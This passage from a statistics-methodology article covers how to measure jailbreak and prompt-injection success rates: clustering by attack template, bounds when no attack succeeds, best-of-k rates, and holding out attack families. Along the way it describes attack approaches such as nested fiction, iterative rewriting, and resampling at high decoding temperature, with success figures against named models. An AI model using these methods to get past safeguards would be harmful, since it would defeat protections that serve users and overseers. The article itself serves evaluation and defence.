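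Benchmarks with more families give steadier results. *SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 pairs of situations in which one fact decides whether an AI agent's next action is safe. The pairs come from 43 template families, and both situations in a pair use the same template. Clustering by template family instead of by pair hardly changed the results of tests comparing six models, and leaving out any one family did not change the main conclusions.

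*What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark for research ideas, drew 1,200 comparisons from 200 groups, and the comparisons within each group shared the same background papers. Accounting for this clustering widened the intervals for individual models by 11% to 27%, but the models' ranking was the same in all 10,000 resamples.

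## What do zero successes and best-of-k rates mean when attempts are related?

When every attempt fails, most of the methods described so far stop working. The clustered standard error is zero and the cluster bootstrap resamples only failures, so both give an interval from 0% to 0%, even though a model that refused 500 prompts may still answer the next one. A *best-of-k rate* is the share of requests for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. The usual formula for predicting it assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is rarely true of templated attacks.

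### The rule of three

Suppose that n independent attempts each have the same chance of success, p. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, and ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, so the bound is about 3/n. Kaur credits this *rule of three* to a 1983 medical article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 500 failures, both the rule and the exact formula give 0.6%.

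The exact formula is the zero-success case of the *Clopper-Pearson interval*, which works for any number of successes in independent attempts. The bound is one-sided, so the whole 5% risk of error is on the upper side. A two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% on that side, which raises the upper limit to 0.74%.

For the success rate on a fixed set of prompts, the 0.6% upper bound holds however closely the prompts are related, provided that the model's responses are independent. If some prompts are more likely to succeed than others, 500 straight failures are even less likely than if every prompt had the average chance. Clustering matters when the tester wants to generalize to other templates.

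### Zero successes in twenty families

In a new invented example, a tester puts 25 base requests into each of 20 templates, and the model refuses all 500 prompts. If attempts with the same template always have the same outcome, the tester has only 20 independent results, and the upper bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%.

For each template, the tester can record only whether any of its 25 attempts succeeded. Twenty independent failures put the chance that a new template would have any success below 14%. The average success rate cannot be higher than that chance, so the 14% bound holds however strongly a template's attempts are correlated. It is 23 times the bound for independent attempts. With ten templates instead of 20, it would be 26%.

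The beta-binomial model covers the cases in between. Suppose the true population rate is 1% and ρ is 0.1. The templates' chances of success then follow a Beta(0.09, 8.91) distribution. A theorem in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* gives the chance that every attempt in a family fails. For a family of 25, it is the product

(8.91/9) × (9.91/10) × (10.91/11) × … × (32.91/33) = 0.884.

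If all attempts were independent, the chance would be 0.99²⁵, or 0.778. The difference compounds over 20 families, so the chance of no success at all is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%, for independent attempts and about 8% for clustered ones. In this population, most templates almost never work and a few work fairly often, so a sample of 20 can easily miss those few.

The value of ρ alone doesn't determine the chance of seeing no success. Suppose instead that 91% of templates never work and the other 9% succeed on about 11% of attempts. The population rate is still 1% and ρ is still 0.1, but that chance is now about 16%.

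### Why not use the effective sample size?

With ρ at 0.1, the beta-binomial model gives an upper bound of 1.2% for zero successes in 500 attempts. Dividing 500 by the design effect of 3.4 and putting the resulting effective sample size of 147 into the Clopper-Pearson formula gives a higher bound of 2.0%.

| Assumed ρ (invented data, 0 of 500 in 20 families) | Beta-binomial bound | Bound from effective sample size |
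|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| 0.233 | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| 0.43 | 3.3% | 6.6% |
| 1 | 14% | 14% |

The two methods disagree because a design effect corrects the variance of a success rate, and the chance of getting exactly zero successes depends on more than the variance. If the true rate is 1%, 147 independent attempts would all fail 23% of the time, not 8%. Kaur also objects that the Clopper-Pearson interval is defined for a whole number of independent trials, and 500 / 3.4 is not a whole number. Kaur advises calculating the exact interval from the actual counts and reporting it alongside an interval from a model that includes the dependence.

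Such a model needs a value for ρ, which can't be estimated from a result with no successes. The variation between templates and the variation within them are both zero, so the estimate is zero divided by zero. The tester has to borrow ρ from other tests, and the higher values in the table come from attacks that often succeed. Because ρ on the probability scale tends to be lower when success is rare, those rows may be too pessimistic for a model that refuses nearly everything. The safest course is to report the bound for a few plausible values of ρ, along with the 14% that requires no assumption about ρ.

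### What can a clean result rule out?

Kaur uses the term *false certification* for the chance that a model with a given rate of harmful responses produces none in a test. For a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, that chance is 0.5% if the true rate is 1%, 59% if the rate is 0.1%, and 95% if the rate is 0.01%. Keeping the chance below 5% takes 299 prompts at a rate of 1% and 2,995 at 0.1%. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough to test for common failures but far too small to test for rare ones.

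Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should shift someone's belief about a model's rate. If the rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a clean run of 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, which is strong evidence for it. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the clean run is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate. A single success would then be stronger evidence than a clean run, since one success in 520 is about 1.5 times as likely at the higher rate.

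These figures assume that the prompts are approximately independent, and Kaur notes that clustering always raises the chance of a clean result. Under the beta-binomial model, if the 520 prompts came in 52 families of ten with ρ at 0.1, the chance of falsely certifying a model with a true attack success rate of 1% would rise from 0.5% to 2.6%. A clean run would then be about six times as likely at the lower rate as at 1%, instead of 14 times.

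Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports tests of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. Anthropic made ten attempts in each of 129 browser environments with its strongest safeguards on, and none succeeded. Treating the 1,290 attempts as independent gives an upper bound of 0.23%. Treating the environments as the replicates gives 2.3%, which is the better figure for new environments of the same kind. A second run with the model's extended thinking off also had no successes, but it used the same environments, so there are still 129 replicates rather than 258.

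Drawing more responses is a slow way to find rare failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a faster one, *importance sampling*. The method creates unsafe versions of the model that give harmful responses more often, samples from those, and weights the results to estimate how often the original model would give the same responses. This can measure a very small chance of harm from a particular prompt, but it provides no information about templates that nobody has tried.

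### Is a failed campaign one trial or a hundred?

Suppose an expert runs a campaign of 100 prompts, revising each one based on the last response, and all 100 fail. The rule of three would put the success rate below 3%, but Kaur counts the campaign as a single trial. An expert who starts from an unproductive idea may spend all 100 prompts on versions of it. The exact upper bound for one failed trial is 95%, so a single campaign provides almost no information about how often such campaigns succeed. If ten campaigns by different people who shared no information all failed, the bound would fall to 26%.

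One failed campaign can still be good evidence that a model is acceptable if the campaign would usually have broken an unsafe model but not an acceptable one. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so a single failure multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no successful attacks to provide as much evidence on whether a model's rate is 0.1% or 0.05%. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, its failure multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

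To know which kind of campaign they have, testers need to try it on a model they already know is vulnerable. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed against these models.

Public challenges raise the same problem on a larger scale. Willison (2026) discusses one in which 6,000 prompt injection attempts failed. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the success rate below 0.05%. Willison still advises against deploying a system where a successful attack could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through. The 6,000 failures are evidence only about the methods those participants tried, and many of them may have tried similar things.

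### From one attempt to several

A best-of-k rate is easy to mistake for a rate per response. In the Claude 2 model card, four of 328 prompts (1.2%) drew at least one harmful response, but the model responded to each prompt five times, so 1.2% is a best-of-five rate. Kaur treats the prompts as independent units and calculates an exact interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for this rate.

Users receive single responses, so Kaur considers the rate per response more relevant, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. If the prompt that worked about half the time drew two or three harmful responses out of five, and each of the other three drew between one and five, the total was between 5 and 18 out of 1,640, or 0.3% to 1.1%.

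Testers often convert one kind of rate into the other with the formula

best-of-k rate = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The best-of-k rate follows from the same reasoning as the rule of three. If k attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, they all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an attack with a 1% chance per attempt, which has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. They add that the formula may not hold for adaptive attacks or requests that differ in difficulty.

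The ten templates in the original invented benchmark, whose success rates range from 4% to 72%, show how large the error can be. Suppose each template's rate is its chance of success on every request, and an attacker picks one template at random and uses it to collect k responses.

| Responses per request (invented data) | Formula with the average rate of 30% | Average over the ten templates |
|---|---|---|
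| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 46% |
| 5 | 83% | 68% |
| 10 | 97% | 82% |
| 50 | Over 99.9% | 98.5% |

With ten responses, the formula predicts that 2.8% of requests will survive, but the correct share is 18%. Nearly all of the surviving requests were paired with one of the weaker templates. Template A alone fails ten times in a row on 66% of its requests, and the strong templates can't offset this because their success rate is capped at 100%. The formula is right only if every attempt has the same chance of success, and when chances vary between families, it always overestimates the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeds.

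The beta-binomial model does much better. With an average of 30% and ρ at 0.233, it predicts 81% for ten responses.

The 82% is also uncertain. The best-of-ten rates of individual templates range from 34% to almost 100%. Based on their spread, the 95% interval for the average rate across templates in general is about 66% to 98%.

An attacker could also use ten attempts to try each template once. At least one template then succeeds on 98.5% of requests if the templates succeed independently, but on only 72% if they all succeed on the same easy requests. "Best of ten" can therefore describe several different quantities, even for one model and one set of templates.

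### Working backwards from a best-of-k rate

The error reverses when someone infers the chance of success per attempt from a best-of-k rate. Solving the formula for p with the 82% from the invented templates gives 16%, about half the true average of 30%.

Nguyen and colleagues warn against drawing this inference from their own test of Llama 2, in which the Qwen3 judge counted half of the 50 plain requests as successes after 100 responses each. The formula gives a 0.7% chance of success per response, which is correct only if all requests were equally difficult. Otherwise the average chance is higher, so 0.7% is a minimum. There were no successes among 50 single responses, which gives an upper bound of about 6%. The average could be anywhere between those figures, apart from sampling error in the best-of-100 rate.

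Judge errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its mistakes are independent, a request that never succeeds still has a 63% chance of at least one false success in 100 responses. Nguyen and colleagues checked the results by hand and put the success rate at about 42% instead of 50%, though they call this an informal estimate. A judge that only looked for the absence of refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100%.

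### Experiments with repeated sampling

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which one attack had an ASR of 89% and another had 31%. The 89% was a best-of-392 rate, while the 31% came from a single response per request. A request with at least a 1% chance of success per response has at least a 98% chance of one success in 392, so the gap was poor evidence that the first attack was better.

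That attack worked by changing the model's *decoding settings*, which control how it chooses each word. Raising one of them, the *temperature*, makes the choice more random. Chouldechova and colleagues tested 100 harmful requests under 49 settings and collected 49 responses from Llama 2 for each combination. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature.

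An average success rate of 20% can come from very different patterns. If 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do, the best-of-49 rate is also 20%, but if every request has a 20% chance on each try, it is more than 99.9%. As temperature increased, the measured results moved from something like the first pattern towards the second. Many requests became less likely to succeed, but others went from almost no chance to a small one, which is often enough for at least one success in 49 tries.

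Chouldechova and colleagues also tested whether elaborate attacks do better than repeating a plain request. They took 160 requests from an earlier study of 17 jailbreaks and sent each one, unaltered, to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model 50 times at a high temperature. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the earlier study had scored 88% with about 50 tries per request, and many of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable. The earlier study's baseline had allowed only one response per request. They recommend comparing a best-of-k attack with sending the unaltered request k times.

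Changing the number of attempts can also reverse a ranking. When Nguyen and colleagues compared attacks on Vicuna, nested fiction succeeded on 32% of requests with one response each, and rewriting succeeded on 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds each. When they allowed nested fiction five responses and rewriting only one search of up to five rounds, nested fiction rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. As they point out, this also changed the number of starting points for rewriting, so the reversal can't be attributed to the response limit alone.

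The formula overestimates the gain for nested fiction. Five independent attempts at 32% would succeed on 85% of requests, but the actual figure was 66%, a shortfall we would expect if some requests are harder than others. For rewriting, it makes sense to count each whole search as one attempt. Five independent searches at 16% would succeed on 58% of requests, and the actual 64% is well within the range expected by chance with 50 requests.

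Even when two attacks get the same number of attempts, which one ranks higher can depend on that number. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. The attack with the lower success rate on a single attempt had the higher rate at 15 attempts. The study explains such reversals with a beta-binomial model, in which the chance of success varies between requests. If all requests had the same chance, doubling the number of attempts would square the share of requests with no success, so 10% would become 1%. In the beta-binomial model, doubling a large number of attempts only divides that share by about 2^α, where α is the first parameter of the beta distribution. With α at 0.3, 10% would become about 8%. A small α means that many requests have almost no chance of success, so further attempts on them add few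 successes.

Kempner Institute's *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* reaches a related conclusion from the distribution of safe-response probabilities across AdvBench prompts. For large k, the surviving share depends on the safest end of that distribution. It falls exponentially if even the safest prompts have some fixed chance of failure, but slowly if some prompts are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe.

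In the beta-binomial study, the curve fitted to 100 attempts per request predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler baseline. The model gives each request its own chance of success but has no separate effect for templates, so the forecast applies to more attempts of the same kind, not to new attacks.

### Many attempts on few scenarios

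Published tests of leading models show the same shortfall. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong prompt injections in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100.

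In a more extreme example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where the model operated a computer. With extended thinking and no extra safeguards, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in a single scenario. If each attempt had independently had the same chance of success, we would expect about 66% of the scenarios to have had at least one success.

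Even with successes this concentrated, ρ is only about 0.07, because the attacker still failed more than 90% of the time in the one scenario it broke. But with 200 attempts per scenario, the design effect is about 15, so the 2,800 attempts have an effective sample size of fewer than 200. The estimate is rough because it depends on one scenario.

Anthropic reports both rates, and they don't always move together. In a coding test with 40 scenarios, the share of successful attempts against another model, Claude Mythos 5, fell from 0.45% to 0.41% when a safeguard was added, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. Neither change is large enough to show whether the safeguard helped.

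### When every attempt must succeed

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) set the opposite condition, counting a prompt as successful only if k verdicts in a row are harmful. They argue that a jailbreak that works once in ten tries should not count the same as one that works every time. Raising k from one to ten lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all eleven combinations of attack, model and judge that they tested. PAIR's rate, for example, fell from 96% to 80%.

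The paper attributes the whole decline to randomness in the judge, rather than to attacks failing when repeated. When the judge's temperature was set to zero, so that it gave the same verdict each time, the success rate was the same for one verdict as for ten. For another attack, the ten-verdict rate was 86% at temperature zero and 32% at the highest judge temperature.

For the same average chance, unequal chances raise this measure but lower a best-of-k rate. If every PAIR prompt had a 96% chance of being judged harmful each time, only 66% would be judged harmful ten times in a row, but 80% were, so some prompts must get that verdict much more reliably than others. If each of the ten invented templates succeeded at the average rate of 30%, three attempts would all succeed 2.7% of the time, but averaging over the templates' different rates gives 7.7%.

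Monteuuis and colleagues ran each attack with five random seeds per prompt and calculated their intervals using the number of prompt-seed pairs as the sample size. This treats results from the same prompt as independent.

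## How should a benchmark be designed and reported?

A tester with a fixed budget can add templates or run more attempts with the existing ones. A new template costs more, because someone has to find or write it and check that it isn't a copy, while another attempt needs only a model response and a judge's verdict. But ten templates with a ρ of 0.233 can never provide more information than 43 independent attempts, however many times they are used, so at some point adding a template becomes a better use of the budget.

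### Dividing the budget

Suppose each new template costs c₂ and each attempt costs c₁. With m attempts per template, a budget of B pays for B / (c₂ + mc₁) templates. By the design-effect formula, the variance of the ASR is σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m] divided by the number of templates, so

variance = (σ² / B) × (c₂ + mc₁) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m].

When the two brackets are multiplied out, only two terms depend on m. The term mc₁ρ grows with m, because money spent on attempts can't go on templates. The term c₂(1 − ρ)/m shrinks with m, because more attempts average out chance. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

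m = √( (c₂ / c₁) × (1 − ρ) / ρ ).

If a template costs as much as 100 attempts and ρ is 0.233, the best number of attempts per template is √(100 × 0.767 / 0.233), or about 18. The invented benchmark's ten templates and 500 attempts would then cost as much as 1,500 attempts. The table shows other ways to spend that budget.

| Requests per template (invented data) | Templates | Attempts | Effective sample size | Standard error |
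|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 | 70 | 36 | 7.7 points |
| 15 | 13 | 195 | 46 | 6.9 points |
| 25 | 12 | 300 | 46 | 6.9 points |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 40 | 7.3 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 21 | 10.1 points |

Numbers near the best value work almost as well, so a rough estimate of the costs is enough. The last row is the bad choice because it has the most attempts and provides the least information.

The tester also has to guess ρ. With the rough values from earlier, the best number of requests per template would be 70 for PAIR (ρ = 0.02) and about 12 for the code attack (ρ = 0.43). Copas and Hooper (2021), in *Optimal design of cluster randomized trials allowing unequal allocation of clusters*, address the same problem in medical trials that assign whole groups of people to a treatment. They advise choosing a design that works across the plausible range of ρ and keeps enough groups for the planned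 analysis. The tester could also estimate ρ partway through and adjust the plan. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* describes this approach but warns that nobody knows when the early estimate is stable enough to use.

The formula assumes that each template gets its own random draw of requests. If all 13 templates in the second row shared the same 15 requests, and requests accounted for 10% of the variance, the effective sample size would fall from 46 to 36. Drawing separate requests for each template from a longer list avoids this loss. It makes comparisons between templates noisier, but not comparisons between models, as long as every model gets the same prompts.

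A comparison between models also needs a sample large enough to detect the difference that matters. In an example from Miller, detecting a three-point difference 80% of the time takes 969 independent questions. If ρ for the difference were 0.1 and each template had 18 requests, the tester would need about 2,600 prompts from 145 templates.

### When to stop resampling

The budget could also go on repeated responses to the same prompts. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) shows, for its own measure of how models differ, that one response per prompt is best when new independent prompts cost nothing extra. When prompts are scarce, Miller gives a rule for when to stop. With K responses to each of n independent prompts,

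variance of the average = [ Var(x) + E(σᵢ²)/K ] / n,

where Var(x) is the variance between the prompts' true success rates and E(σᵢ²) is the average variance of responses to the same prompt. Once E(σᵢ²)/K is much smaller than Var(x), more responses barely help. If success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, a second response cuts the variance by a third, four responses cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two-thirds.

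Collecting a second response to each prompt may help less with jailbreak prompts. In the earlier invented example, 100 prompts always succeed, 300 always fail and 100 succeed half the time. A second response to every prompt would cut the variance by 12% if the prompts were independent. For a claim about attacks in general, the reduction would be about 1%, because most of the variance comes from the choice of templates.

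*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) sampled ten responses to each jailbreak prompt. For most prompts all ten got the same score, but for nearly one in five the scores ranged from the minimum to the maximum. Extra responses are therefore wasted on many prompts when the aim is to estimate an average rate, but they can reveal failures that a single response would miss. They are also needed to measure a best-of-k rate.

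A small pilot can show where the variation comes from. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* began with 30 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and found that differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. The plan was to use all 170 remaining questions before adding new wordings. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) divided 1,100 responses between new programming tasks and repeats of selected tasks. Their method gave narrower intervals than uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

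Miller advises against setting the model's temperature to zero to remove random variation, even though this may need less computation than other methods. It changes the behaviour under test and can turn small differences between prompts into large ones. In one of Miller's examples, it triples the variance between questions.

### What makes a template a new replicate?

If a tester paraphrases template J twelve times, the benchmark has 13 texts but only one family. To support a claim about attacks in general, the templates should differ in the ways that real attacks differ. They should come from different authors and places, such as public forums, research papers and automated searches, and work by different mechanisms, such as role-play or encoding. Ten templates from five people who wrote two each may be closer to five replicates than ten. A tester who records each template's author, origin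 and mechanism can later check for dependence among templates by clustering on each of these.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tries to measure redundancy from how attacks are built. It lists the components of each attack, drops any component that all the attacks share, and defines the similarity of two attacks as the number of components they have in common divided by the number that appear in either. Those similarities take the place of correlations in a version of Kish's formula,

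effective number = (Σw)² / (wᵀRw),

where w holds the attacks' weights and R their similarities. Ten equally weighted attacks in which every pair had a similarity of 0.5 would count as 1.8.

This is useful for planning because it needs no test results beyond the weights. But attacks with the same components can succeed on different requests, so 1.8 is not an effective sample size in the statistical sense. The method also can't detect a weakness shared by the whole set. If every attack used role-play, role-play would drop out of the comparison.

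### Duplicates and weights

Removing duplicates also changes what the ASR measures. For example, *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) evaluates a model that screens prompts for attacks. The model had seen some of the test data in training, so its developers recalculated its score without the affected category, and the share of attacks it caught fell from 80.6% to 78.4%. That category was a whole family of attacks, and the model had caught 99.6% of them, so the new score described a different mix of attacks.

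The invented data allow at least three answers to how often attacks succeed:

- With equal weight for each template, the rate is 30%.
- If H, I and J turn out to be versions of one template, and the tester counts them as a single family, the rate is 23%.
- If half of real attacks use template J and the other nine templates share the rest equally, the rate weighted by use is 49%.

Weighting templates equally suits a claim about the variety of known attacks, while weighting them by how often they are used suits a claim about what a deployed model will face. The use-weighted rate is less precise, because putting half the weight on one template leaves the equivalent of only 3.6 equally weighted templates. Duplicates can be worth keeping in a random sample from a log of real attacks, because the number of copies shows how popular an attack is. The tester should choose the weights and the rule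 for duplicates before seeing the results, since a choice made afterwards could move the rate by 26 points.

### Holding out whole templates

Families also matter when someone tests a detector of jailbreak prompts or a patched model. Suppose a developer trains the invented model to refuse a random half of the 500 prompts and then tests it on the other half. All ten templates appear in both halves, so a model that had only learned to recognise those templates would pass, even with no improvement against an eleventh. To measure performance on new templates, the tester has to keep whole templates out of training.

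The same leak can occur through requests. In *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), a comparison of AI judges, 16 models answered every question, so a random split would have put answers to one question in both the training and test data. The study instead kept all the answers to a question in the same set. *DriftNet* (2026), which tests a prompt injection detector, uses each task template in only one of its training, validation and test sets.

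*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much the split between training and test data can matter. Fomin collected 105,000 harmless and malicious prompts from 18 datasets and trained detectors on the internal activity of language models as they read each prompt. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one. For Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.996 with a random split and 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

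This may be partly because a detector can learn to recognise datasets instead of attacks. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time, and many of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts. But this may not explain the whole drop, because accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points across five datasets that contain both.

Fomin's interval for the 0.912 is 0.911 to 0.915, calculated as if the 105,000 prompts were independent. But accuracy ranged from 43% on one held-out dataset to 99.6% on another. For a claim about new datasets, the replicates are the datasets, and there were only 17 after Fomin merged two of them.

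Other studies have found little or no drop. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, trained a detector that caught 98.3% of jailbreaks when the data were split at random. When they held out one type of jailbreak at a time, it caught between 92% and 100%. The lowest figure was for appeals to ethics, the type least like the others. Three of the other four types belonged to one broader group, so when one of them was held out, similar jailbreaks stayed in the training data. Another classifier had assigned many of the type labels, and its mistakes could have left some examples of the held-out type in training.

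*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports an average detection rate of 99.98% across four held-out attack families. Its harmless training and test prompts came from the same pool, which may have made the task easier. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), 68% of the test cases shared a rule with the training data, but removing them left AUC almost unchanged, at 0.962 compared with 0.956. In one subject area, AUC fell from 0.909 to 0.731, though only 31 cases remained.

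Testers therefore can't assume the size of the drop and have to measure it by holding out attack families. What to hold out depends on the claim. Holding out templates from one website tests performance on new templates of the kind found there, but a claim about other sources requires holding out whole sources. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) reports that its bootstrap intervals cover only the attack families it observed, not unseen strategies. It also found that improving a detector's coverage of one family could reduce its coverage of others, which an average across families would hide.

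### A minimum report

The table shows a minimum report for the first invented model.

| Item | Entry (invented data) |
|---|---|
| Estimand | Average single-response success rate of templates of this kind on harmful requests, with equal weight for each template |
| Selection | Source, author and mechanism of each template; source of the requests; rule for duplicates |
| Counts | 10 templates, 50 requests, 500 attempts, one response per prompt |
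| Unit of analysis | Template |
| Attack success rate | 30% |
| ρ within templates | 0.233 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.52) |
| Effective sample size | About 40 (19 to 75) |
| Interval ignoring templates | 26% to 34% |
| Interval clustered by template | 13% to 47% |
| Rates by template | 4%, 8%, 10%, 16%, 20%, 28%, 36%, 46%, 60%, 72% |
| Data | One row per attempt, with labels for the template, request and response |

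Miller likewise recommends reporting the number of clusters beside the number of questions. Giving both intervals shows readers how much the templates matter. For a best-of-k rate or an adaptive search, the report should also state k, the stopping rule and the number of separate starts, because Nguyen and colleagues found that these choices can reverse a ranking.

The last item is the most useful because readers can use attempt-level data to calculate all the others, including intervals for estimands the tester didn't consider. The data also shows how many more requests succeed when an attacker combines templates, which Maple, Kumar and Tapwal point out is missing from the template rates.

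The data don't need to include any attack text. Arbitrary codes such as "template 7" and "request 31", along with the judge's verdict, are enough to calculate a clustered interval. Coded data would also mostly preserve the secrecy MLCommons wants for its attack assignments.

Kaur proposes a longer reporting template, with 22 fields, for tests that find no harmful responses. A developer would complete it for each model and each category of harm. Its fields include the trial unit, exact counts, ρ, the effective sample size and a bound that allows for clustering. They also cover items missing from the table above, such as the success rate on held-out attack families and how often the same procedure breaks a model known to be unsafe. The form has no fields for rates by attack template, an interval for ρ or attempt-level data.

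In the formula for the effective sample size, the template defines m as the number of responses per prompt. It should be the size of the family, as it is in Kaur's own discussion of clustering. A tester with one response per prompt would enter m = 1 and get an effective sample size of 500 for the invented benchmark instead of 40.

### What developers and software provide

Published reports fall well short of either list. None of the nine disclosures in Kaur's preliminary review described how the trials were related, and only one result gave exact numbers for both harmful outcomes and trials. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 is more helpful because it gives the number of scenarios as well as attempts, so readers can calculate a rough interval using scenarios as the replicates.

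Lack of software is no longer a good reason to ignore clustering. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, can calculate clustered standard errors once the user names the variable that identifies the families. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, it also offers a cluster bootstrap and a t interval that accounts for the number of clusters. Another option gives every group equal weight. But most of its scorers report a plain standard error by default.

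For results recorded as success or failure, the documentation recommends the Wilson interval instead, which never goes below 0% or above 100%. With clustered data, Inspect calculates it using an effective sample size. On the invented data, the usual Wilson multiplier of 1.96 would give about 18% to 45%. This is narrower than the t interval of 13% to 47% because it doesn't account for there being only ten templates. With so few templates, the t interval is safer, though neither interval suits a result with no successes.

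evalci, the Python library from Chandrahas, reads results from two widely used evaluation programs into a common table. The table has columns for the item, model and score, and optional ones for the subset and the response number, but no column specifically for the template. Its cluster bootstrap can resample templates only if the tester has kept those labels, and its Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals assume independent results.

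### When is a small or related sample good enough?

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that jailbreak datasets are too small, but they also give reasons for using small ones. Strong attacks take a lot of computation. GCG, an automated attack that searches for text to add to a request, runs the target network 256,000 times per prompt with its default settings. Small tests let researchers try ideas quickly and let groups with little money take part. Machine learning has also made progress before with flawed measurements.

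A small sample can be enough when the effect is large. If an attack succeeds on 50 out of 50 independent requests, the lower 95% bound on its success rate is 94%. Beyer and colleagues cite work in which 100 carefully chosen questions closely predicted scores on the full MMLU. That result supports using a subset to estimate the success rate on a fixed set of prompts, but it doesn't show that a few templates can represent attacks outside the benchmark.

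Testing on a subset of prompts can also create work for other researchers. Beyer and colleagues found studies that used subsets of 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts, often with little or no explanation of how the researchers chose them. Anyone who wants a fair comparison then has to rerun the older attacks on the new subset. Beyer and colleagues recommend using the full dataset or, if that takes too many resources, a standard subset.

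Evaluation settings can be a larger source of error than sampling. When Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on one model under several reasonable configurations, its success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Removing the system message, the standing instructions that come before a user's prompt, lowered the rate to 47%. Adding templates would not remove such differences, so a report should also give the model and judge settings.

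Red-teamers who are looking for faults rather than measuring a rate may need related attempts. For example, a developer who has fixed a weakness might send 50 paraphrases of the attack that exposed it, to check that the fix doesn't depend on the original wording. Those 50 results are good evidence about that weakness, but adding them to a benchmark's ASR would give one attack far too much weight.

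Cost is a good reason to test ten templates instead of 100, but it doesn't justify a binomial interval. The tester already knows which template and request produced each prompt, so they can calculate a clustered interval without collecting more model responses. A wide interval may be enough for a quick internal check. If a published ranking or a decision to release a model depends on the result, the tester needs to test more templates or limit the claim to the ones tested.
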